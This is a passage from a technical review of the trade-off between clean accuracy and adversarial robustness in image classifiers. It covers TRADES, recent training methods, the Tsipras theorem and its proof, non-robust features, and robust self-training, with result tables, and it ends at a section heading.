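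These runs also show roughly how uncertain VanillaBench's baselines are. Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 scored 95.09% on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel's reference value is 93.02%. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel's value is 96.0%, while Hou and Liu got 95.37% and RobustBench's undefended copy has 94.78%. Differences in training recipe can therefore shift a matched gap by one or two points in either direction, which is enough to explain any of the small positive gaps but far too little to explain the averages.

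### TRADES: a weight on robustness

The training budget is one way to choose a point on the trade-off. Another is to change the loss, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, did with a method called TRADES. They started from the fact that a model can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it misclassifies the image even without an attack, or it gets the clean image right but the image lies so close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, that an allowed change can push it across. The robust error is therefore the sum of a natural error and a boundary error:

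$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 runs, standard training gave ResNet-18 a natural error of 4.9% and a boundary error of 95.1%, because AutoAttack made the network misclassify every image it had classified correctly. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 raised the natural error to 15.9% and cut the boundary error to 52.8%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict between natural and robust error with a one-dimensional example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive at every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always change the answer, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer,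 so its robust error is also 50%. The example proves that the two errors can conflict, but it doesn't establish whether they must on photographs.

TRADES minimises a loss with one term for each kind of error. In the form that most later papers use, it is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here f(x) is the set of class probabilities the network outputs, x′ is any image within the budget around x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean image and its adversarial version, regardless of the correct label. Pure adversarial training doesn't separate these two goals, because its single term measures the loss on the altered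 image against the correct label.

When the weight β is 0, the loss reduces to standard training. Increasing β makes the network's outputs steadier but lowers its clean accuracy. In the extreme, the output would not depend on the image at all, as with the classifier that always outputs "positive". The parameter λ in Zhang and colleagues' two-class version works in reverse, so a large λ favours clean accuracy.

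Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18 with TRADES at two weights. With a weight of 0.2, clean accuracy was 91.5% and accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 was 3.3%. With a weight of 2, clean accuracy fell to 81.9% and accuracy under attack rose to 41.5%. Raising the weight traded clean accuracy for robustness, as intended, but TRADES did not give a better trade-off than plain adversarial training in these runs. Plain adversarial training scored 91.1% and 28.7% on the same measures when trained with a budget of 2, and 84.1% and 43.1% with a budget of 8. Hou and Liu cite earlier work that also got comparable trade-offs from plain adversarial training by adjusting only the budget.

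### Methods that narrow the gap

Several recent methods aim to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness. Three have published results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so they can be roughly compared. The last column shows each team's own results for pure adversarial training. For comparison, Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 had 95.1% clean accuracy.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, budget 8 | Pure adversarial training (clean / AutoAttack) |
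|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, clean and l-infinity version | 89.1% | 46.1% | 84.3% / 44.4% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 82.9% / 46.7% |
| TCN, told the budget of each test | 93.9% | 25.3% | 84.1% / 31.3% |
| TCN, always told to expect 8 | 87.4% | 25.3% | 84.1% / 31.3% |

All three improve on the clean accuracy of earlier robust models, and none reaches that of standard training.

Generalist (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist++*) has the best combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. It trains two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on PGD images, and keeps a running average of their weights. Late in training, both copies periodically restart from that average, which is also the final model. Each copy can have its own learning rate and weight decay, which is impossible when one network minimises a combined loss. In the same experiments,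 mixed adversarial training, with the clean and adversarial losses weighted equally, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 40.1% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was three points higher and its robustness four points lower than with the adversarial loss alone, but its clean accuracy was still well below that of standard training.

Generalist's gains are smaller on ImageNet. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 from 35.0% to 35.9%. Longer training may explain part of the gain, because the figures for plain adversarial training are identical to those of a 2020 model on RobustBench, while Wang and colleagues trained their own network for twice as many epochs as they had used on CIFAR. The paper compares Generalist only with other robust models. Generalist's clean accuracy is still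 10.7 points below the 76.13% baseline for a standard ResNet-50.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed RAAT, the method in *Robust Alignment*, from an experiment on training images near the decision boundary. The network classified these images correctly, but a perturbation a tenth of the usual maximum size was enough to change its answer. Altering the perturbation size for these images during training affected clean accuracy but had almost no effect on the network's final robustness. For images further from the boundary, smaller perturbations reduced robustness considerably. If this holds generally, some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training is lost without any gain in robustness.

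RAAT therefore uses weaker perturbations near the boundary. It also makes two differently cropped or recoloured versions of each image. An added loss term trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of their adversarial versions matches the same blend of its predictions for the clean versions. Clean accuracy improved modestly, by 0.8 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.0 on CIFAR-100, where RAAT scored 58.5% clean and 25.7% under AutoAttack. The gain for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 was 0.05 points, less than the variation between runs. These comparisons, too, include no standard-trained network, and RAAT's clean accuracy of 83.7% on CIFAR-10 is about 11 points below Hou and Liu's.

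TCN, Hou and Liu's own method, comes closest to standard accuracy, but it relies on being given the expected attack budget. The network takes this budget as a second input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. Training draws budgets from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with extra weight on 0. With the budget set to 0, the network classifies 93.9% of unaltered images correctly, 1.2 points below standard training under the same recipe. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether an image is adversarial. If the budget is fixed at 0, clean accuracy stays at 93.9%, but accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8 is only 11.7%. If it is fixed at 8, accuracy under PGD rises to 45.2%, but clean accuracy falls to 87.4%.

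TCN was less robust than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, although Hou and Liu describe it as matching or surpassing plain adversarial training under every attack they tried. At a budget of 8, TCN scored 25.3% and plain adversarial training 31.3%, and with WideResNet-28-10 the scores were 24.5% and 37.5%. The comparison model was itself weak, as the other two teams got 44% to 47% from adversarially trained ResNet-18s. TCN's gain in clean accuracy therefore comes with a loss of robustness that testing with PGD alone does not reveal.

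MixedNUTS (2024) takes a different approach and combines the outputs of two finished classifiers, one robust and one standard, without further training. In RobustBench's figures, the mixtures give up about one point of robust accuracy compared with strong robust networks of the type they contain, and gain between two and eight points of clean accuracy:

| Data set | MixedNUTS (clean / robust) | Robust network alone (clean / robust) |
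|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 95.2% / 69.7% | WideResNet-70-16: 93.3% / 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100, budget 8 | 83.1% / 41.8% | WideResNet-70-16: 75.2% / 42.7% |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | 81.5% / 58.5% | Swin-L: 78.9% / 59.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture is within 0.2 points of the 95.34% that Bunzel uses as the standard score for WideResNet-70-16. But the mixture also contains a standard ResNet-152, so the right baseline is that network alone, and RobustBench has no score for it. The extra clean accuracy comes from adding this network, which was not trained on adversarial images, so the gain is not evidence that adversarial training improves clean accuracy.

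## A constructed data set on which robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that some of the clean accuracy robust models lose may be unavoidable, even with better training methods. They constructed a simple classification problem and proved that no classifier for it can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from.

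### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the problem has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features. The first feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features each follow a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

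Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.01, because the independent noise mostly cancels. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. If p is 0.95, the average predicts the label much more accurately than the strong feature does.

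An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the sign of their average matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature's sign still predicts the label, because a shift of 0.06 cannot make +1 negative.

### Why no classifier escapes

The attack defeats simple averaging, but a cleverer classifier might combine the features in some other way. The theorem rules this out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η,

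$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof compares two kinds of input. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature does not. The overall clean error is then

$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v \le \delta.$$

After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have under the opposite label. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels such clean inputs with probability v, and a wrong answer for the clean input is the right answer for the attacked one. So the classifier gets these attacked inputs right with probability v. By the same argument, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right with probability u. Its accuracy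 under this attack is

$$p\,v + (1-p)\,u.$$

Multiplying the bound on clean error by p/(1 − p) gives

$$p\,v + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which completes the proof.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy is at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier with 1% error can mislabel at most a fifth of them. After the attack, 95% of inputs look like these but have the opposite label, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, and the cap is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. At 96% clean accuracy, the cap rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, the most the bound allows. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the best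 possible robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed what training would produce for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to get every example right by a margin. They assumed that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Standard training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features, and both accuracies equal p. The weak features get no weight because of the penalty that Goodfellow and colleagues had found for logistic regression, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin, but the penalty subtracts at least 2η, so using the feature lowers the margin overall.

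### What the theorem assumes

The proof does not use a training set, so the trade-off holds even with unlimited data or complete knowledge of the distribution. The proof also does not restrict the type of classifier, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the result as being about linear classifiers.

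The trade-off requires p to be below 1 and the budget to be large enough to reverse the weak features. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. With a budget of η/2 in the example above, the attacked average would still be centered 1.5 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign would be right 93% of the time.

The theorem holds for any training loss, so adding clean inputs to the training batches cannot remove the trade-off in this problem. Tsipras and colleagues also tried training on CIFAR-10 with batches that were half clean and half adversarial. Their network had 92.2% clean accuracy after standard training.

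| Budget (255 scale) | Clean, mixed | Clean, pure | Robust, mixed | Robust, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Mixed training recovered up to five points of clean accuracy and lost up to four points of robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy stayed below that of standard training at every budget.

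### Do photographs have weak features too?

The constructed problem is relevant to image classifiers only if photographs also contain patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined such patterns and looked for them. In their definition a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a problem with two classes, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

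$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. In the constructed problem with p = 0.95, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and a shift of 0.06 reduces it only to 0.84. The average of the weak features is useful but non-robust, because the same shift makes its correlation negative.

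To test whether real images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image until a standard network assigned it to a different, chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

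With targets chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. A small part of this could come from robust features that the alteration had also affected. A second version ruled this out by relabelling every image of a class with the same wrong class. Relying on robust features would then give the wrong answer, yet the network still scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad kinds of animal, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%.

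This is good evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features and that standard networks learn them. But some adversarial examples do not depend on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a classifier needs non-robust features to be accurate. It does in the constructed problem, because the strong feature alone is wrong 5% of the time. But Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which standard training produces a non-robust classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and robust. If photographs resemble this second problem, the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable.

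### The case from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that it is avoidable. They measured how far apart images of different classes are, taking the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any single pixel value. If every two images from different classes are more than twice the budget apart, no altered image can be within reach of both classes. These are the smallest distances that they found, converted to the 255 scale:

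| Data set | Usual budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. The distance is more than twice the budget in every row.

If classes are separated, an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose that classes are at least 2r apart and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its assigned class does not change. The distances also change gradually as the input moves, a property called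 local Lipschitzness, which Yang and colleagues regard as the goal of robust training.

One direct reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that the classes in their constructed distribution are not separated. They overlap because normal distributions extend without limit, and the theorem needs a perturbation budget as large as the distance between the class means. Image benchmarks have clear gaps between classes and use budgets much smaller than those gaps, so on this view the theorem is correct but irrelevant to them.

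Separation in a finite sample does not establish that the distribution behind it allows a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the constructed problem with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test even though, by the theorem, no such classifier exists for this distribution.

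Yang and colleagues' own control experiment supports the same conclusion. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell only from 54 to 32, still twice the 16 that separation requires, even though no classifier could do better than chance on new images with random labels. Large distances are therefore partly a result of comparing thousands of pixels at once. The measurements prove that some classifier is accurate and robust on the images in these data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that extending this conclusion to new images requires assuming that the data sets represent the whole distribution.

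That assumption is plausible for photographs, since people can recognise a dog after every pixel has changed by up to 8. But a robust classifier still might not match the accuracy of 95% or more that standard networks reach on CIFAR-10, because those networks may rely partly on patterns that people do not use.

### The case from the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, placed the fault in the loss that adversarial training minimises. Write p(y|x) for the true probabilities of the labels given an image x, and f(x′) for the network's output on an altered image x′. The usual robust error compares that output with the true probabilities at the original image. Their replacement, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares it with the true probabilities at the altered image:

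$$\begin{aligned}
\text{usual:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big] \\
\text{SCORE:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and that slightly blurring its ears lowers the probability to 0.7. A network that outputs 0.9 and 0.7 is correct for both images. The usual error penalises it by about 0.12 for the blurred image, because that error compares every output within the perturbation budget with 0.9. The true probabilities therefore do not minimise the usual error, and training to reduce it pushes the network towards outputs that are too uniform. Under SCORE the true probabilities have an error of zero, and accuracy and robustness have the same optimum.

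Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs, so Pang and colleagues could not minimise SCORE directly. Instead, they used the triangle inequality to show that, for any true distance measure, SCORE is at most the usual error plus a constant that depends only on the data. KL divergence is not a distance measure, so they replaced it with squared error, which is the square of a distance measure. In practice, the proposal changes the formula for comparing outputs and keeps the rest of adversarial training.

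The gains were modest. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, squared error with a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 82.8% with pure adversarial training, and from 81.5% to 83.8% with TRADES. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% and robustness stayed about the same. Much of that gain appears to come from a lower weight on the robustness term, since squared error with a weight of 6 reached only 86.6% clean accuracy.

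The redefinition also doesn't change how robustness is tested. Benchmarks score the predicted class, not the probabilities, and Pang and colleagues assume that the correct class stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. Under that assumption, both definitions give the same robust accuracy. Their argument can therefore explain why a particular loss misdirects training, but it cannot by itself show that a model can achieve high clean and robust accuracy together.

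The assumption fails in the constructed problem. Once an attacker has shifted the weak features, the input looks more like a typical member of the other class. SCORE would count a changed answer as correct, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy would disappear. But someone who needs the original label would still get the wrong answer almost every time.

### From existence to training

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, a network must be able to represent it and adversarial training must be able to find it. Yang and colleagues tested whether networks can represent such a classifier by training them on the test images themselves. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. This shows that a network of ordinary size can fit these 10,000 images robustly, but not that it could be as accurate and robust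 on images it wasn't trained on.

The distinction matters because robust networks fail mainly on new images. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues got 99.8% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. Standard training reached 93.8% clean accuracy on the test images. Dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.2% without improving its robustness. Dropout worked better on SVHN, where TRADES with dropout reached 94.1% clean accuracy, against 96.7% for standard training with dropout.

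Network size may be one obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) examines how large a network must be to represent the robust classifier that separation guarantees. Fitting N training examples with d features robustly takes roughly N × d weights. For some distributions, however, low robust error on new examples requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. This holds even if the perturbation budget is tiny and a straight boundary separates the classes, which makes accurate classification without robustness easy. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k instead. These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that they apply to photographs.

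Computation may be another obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Algorithms in this broad class learn only from estimated averages over the data. Gradient descent can also miss robust solutions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that standard training of certain two-layer networks leads to non-robust classifiers even when the data form widely separated clusters and robust networks exist. That result explains why standard training can fail to produce robustness, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

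The most favourable recent theory assumes that these obstacles are absent. Morris and colleagues allow any classifier for a two-class problem and study the one with the lowest robust error. Under certain conditions on the data, its decision boundary lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. For a fixed distribution, the conflict between robustness and accuracy therefore fades as the budget ε shrinks. Their guarantee for finite data requires on the order of (1/ε)^(Cd) examples, where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For a budget of 8/255 and the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, even C = 1.5 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

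## A regression problem in which the cost comes from too little data

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on new inputs even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists, the model can represent it, and every altered input is correctly labeled. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a constructed problem where this happens, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact conditions for it in linear regression. In both papers the loss of accuracy disappears with enough data, whereas no amount of data removes the trade-off in the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues.

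The starting point was an adversarially trained wide network that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, even under attack, and lost accuracy only on new images. Neither the network's size nor the training algorithm seemed to cause this loss.

### A worked example with three weights

Suppose the true weights of a linear model are (0, 1, 0), so the correct output is the second feature. The only training example is the input (1, 0, 0), with label 0. Any model whose first weight is 0 fits it perfectly, so the training procedure needs a rule for choosing among these models. Theoretical work often uses the minimum-norm rule, which selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares, in this case (0, 0, 0).

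Adding the input (0, 1, 1) with its correct label, 1, requires the second and third weights to sum to 1. Splitting that total evenly gives the smallest sum of squares, so the fit becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5). The third feature now has half the total weight, even though it doesn't affect the true output.

To see whether the extra example helped, suppose that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The expected squared error on a new input is

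$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \lambda_j\,(\hat w_j - w_j)^2,$$

where ŵ is the fitted weight and w the true one. With variances of 1, 1 and 9, the error was 1 before the addition. Afterwards it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. For other variances, the error is λ₂ before and (λ₂ + λ₃)/4 after, so the correctly labelled example does harm whenever

$$\lambda_3 > 3\lambda_2.$$

The weights did move closer to the truth, from a squared distance of 1 to 0.5. But that distance counts all weights equally, as the minimum-norm rule does, while the test error counts a mistake in the third weight nine times as heavily as one in the second. Raghunathan and colleagues trace the harm to this mismatch. They prove that extra correct data can never raise the error when all variances are equal. Extra correct data also cannot raise the error once the data determine every weight. In the example, one more input, (0, 0, 1) with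 label 0, would make the fit exactly (0, 1, 0).

The outcome also depends on the true weights. If they had been (0, 1, 1), the input (0, 1, 1) would have had the label 2, the new fit would have been exactly right, and the error would have fallen from 10 to 0. More generally, if the true second and third weights are a and b, with a positive sum, the extra example does harm when

$$\lambda_3\,(a-3b) > \lambda_2\,(3a-b).$$

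So far the extra input has not resembled an adversarial example, because it is far from the training input and has a different label. Changing the first true weight to 1 fixes this. The training input (1, 0, 0) and the altered input (1 − t, t, t) then both have the label 1, however small t is. Fitting both still forces the second and third weights to sum to 1, so the minimum-norm fit moves from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0.5). The test error again rises from 1 to 2.5, even though the new model's predictions correctly stay the same when any input is altered in this way.

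### Straight lines and staircases

The 2019 paper used a problem that is easier to picture. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, a few are slightly above or below a whole number, and the correct output is the nearest whole number. A graph of the correct outputs looks like a staircase. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, and training favors curves that bend little.

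Standard training on a few examples finds a straight line, which is right at every whole number and slightly wrong just beside it. Adversarial training also has to fit the shifted inputs, so it bends the curve into steps, which can make the curve badly wrong where there are no training examples. Suppose the examples cover the numbers 0 to 4 and the curve must be flat across each step. The curve that bends least stays flat beyond 4, so the model predicts 4 for an input of 9, while the straight line predicts 9. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a family of staircases in which the ratio of the error after training on shifted inputs to the error after standard training grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

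In simulations with noisy labels, adversarial training had higher test error than standard training when there were few examples. The gap closed as examples were added, and eventually adversarial training had the lower error, because it had learned the correct outputs for shifted inputs that rarely appear in the data.

When Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the staircase with a flat line, adversarial training had the lower test error at every sample size. The robust predictor was now as simple as possible, and fitting several inputs to each noisy label made the curve less sensitive to the noise. Without label noise, standard and adversarial training did equally well. The 2020 paper shows that, in linear models, extra correct data can raise the error by a large amount only if the true weights are much more complex, as measured by their sum of squares, than the weights that standard training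 finds.

### CIFAR-10 with fewer images

Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether the staircase result also holds for photographs by training a WideResNet-40-2 on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to all 50,000, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They extrapolated this trend and concluded that more data should eliminate the drop.

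The extrapolation goes well beyond the measurements. With all 50,000 images, Raghunathan and colleagues measured 94.6% clean accuracy after standard training, 94.2% after adversarial training with a budget of 1, and 92.7% with a budget of 2. These runs used the mixed loss with equal weights. They did not use the usual budget of 8 because the network was too small to fit images altered that much. ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, yet adversarial training has usually lowered clean accuracy there too. ImageNet is an imperfect counterexample, however, because it has 1,000 classes and so about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

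### Robust self-training

If the problem is a lack of data, unlabelled images may help, since they are much easier to collect than labelled ones. Robust self-training, which several teams proposed in 2019 as a way to increase robustness, uses them in two steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the labelled images, and use it to label the unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new network on all the images, with both a clean and an adversarial loss.

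The three-weight example shows how this can also restore clean accuracy. Unlabelled inputs show how much each feature varies, even though they contain no information about the correct outputs. In the linear version of robust self-training, the model must fit the labelled data and give the same output for an input and its altered version. Among such models, the procedure picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's.

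The standard fit was (1, 0, 0), and the second and third weights must sum to 1. The procedure therefore minimises ŵ₂² + 9ŵ₃², which gives (1, 0.9, 0.1). The test error is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.1, compared with 1 for standard training and 2.5 for the minimum-norm fit to the altered data.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this version never has a higher test error than the standard model it starts from, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The true weights meet both requirements, so they are among the candidates. Choosing the candidate nearest to the standard model therefore cannot move the estimate further from them, provided that distance is weighted in the same way as the test error. The proof assumes noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

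For CIFAR-10, the unlabelled data were 500,000 pictures from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. With a budget of 8, the results were:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Pure adversarial (PGD) | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
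| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training on the labelled images alone. But the unlabelled images help standard training too, so the fairest way to measure the remaining loss of clean accuracy is to compare methods that use the same images. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and by 4.6 points with them, so adding half a million images removed less than half of the loss.

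The labels from the standard network seem essential. A method that used the same images but trained the network only to give consistent outputs under attack had 83.2% clean accuracy, slightly lower than TRADES had without any extra images.

With small budgets, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training. The smaller network from the subset experiments reached 95.6% with a budget of 1 and 95.2% with a budget of 2, compared with 94.6% after standard training. However, standard training used no unlabelled images. In the larger network, those images alone raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, more than either gain, so the adversarial examples may not have contributed to the improvement.

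Raghunathan and colleagues also tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small image shifts. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, without any extra data. Training on a single random transformation raised it to 95.1%, so searching for the worst one added nothing to clean accuracy. The search did improve accuracy under attack, from 67.7% to 73.9%. Robust self-training brought clean accuracy to 95.8% with either kind of training.

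### When scarce data favour adversarial training

In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few images and lowered it when there were many. The staircase problem suggests the opposite pattern, with adversarial training most harmful when data are scarce.

Tsipras et al. and Raghunathan et al. both found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small subsets of MNIST, and they disagreed only about its effect with plenty of data. On the full set, Tsipras et al. measured 99.3% clean accuracy after standard training and 97.4% after pure adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Raghunathan et al. saw no such drop with the same budget. They attributed the earlier drop to random starting weights that had kept adversarial training from converging.

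Another result in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* supports their explanation. With mixed adversarial training, the network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 89.5% robust accuracy, compared with 89.9% robust accuracy from pure adversarial training. A network could therefore be about as robust without losing the two points of clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.1, both kinds of adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training, but only by 5 and 12 images in 10,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

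The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile, because the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank with more data in one set of experiments and appeared with more data in the other. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that adversarial training could have slightly higher clean accuracy than standard training with one five-hundredth of the data, or about 100 images. Adversarial training may slightly improve clean accuracy with very few images, then reduce it by an amount that grows to a peak and shrinks again as data is added. The two teams used different networks and budgets, so their results cannot simply be joined into one curve.

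Scarce data can plausibly make adversarial training either hurt or help clean accuracy. With few examples, many features match the labels by luck. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 10, or 10% of the tosses; in 10,000 tosses, they differ by about 100, or 1%. A meaningless pixel can look informative by the same kind of chance. Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training of a linear classifier gives weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training ignores pixels whose correlation with the label is below a threshold set by the budget. In a small data set, much of what falls below the threshold is noise, so discarding it should improve accuracy. In a large one, the noise has mostly averaged out, so the threshold removes more features that would have helped.

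The problem in the staircase example works against this benefit, because fitting the altered inputs may require a complicated function that a few examples do not determine. Which effect is larger depends on how simple the robust rule is. The rule is probably quite simple for black-and-white digits and more complicated for photographs, which would explain why the gains on photographs are smaller and rarer. Neither team measured this complexity directly.

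### More data can also hurt

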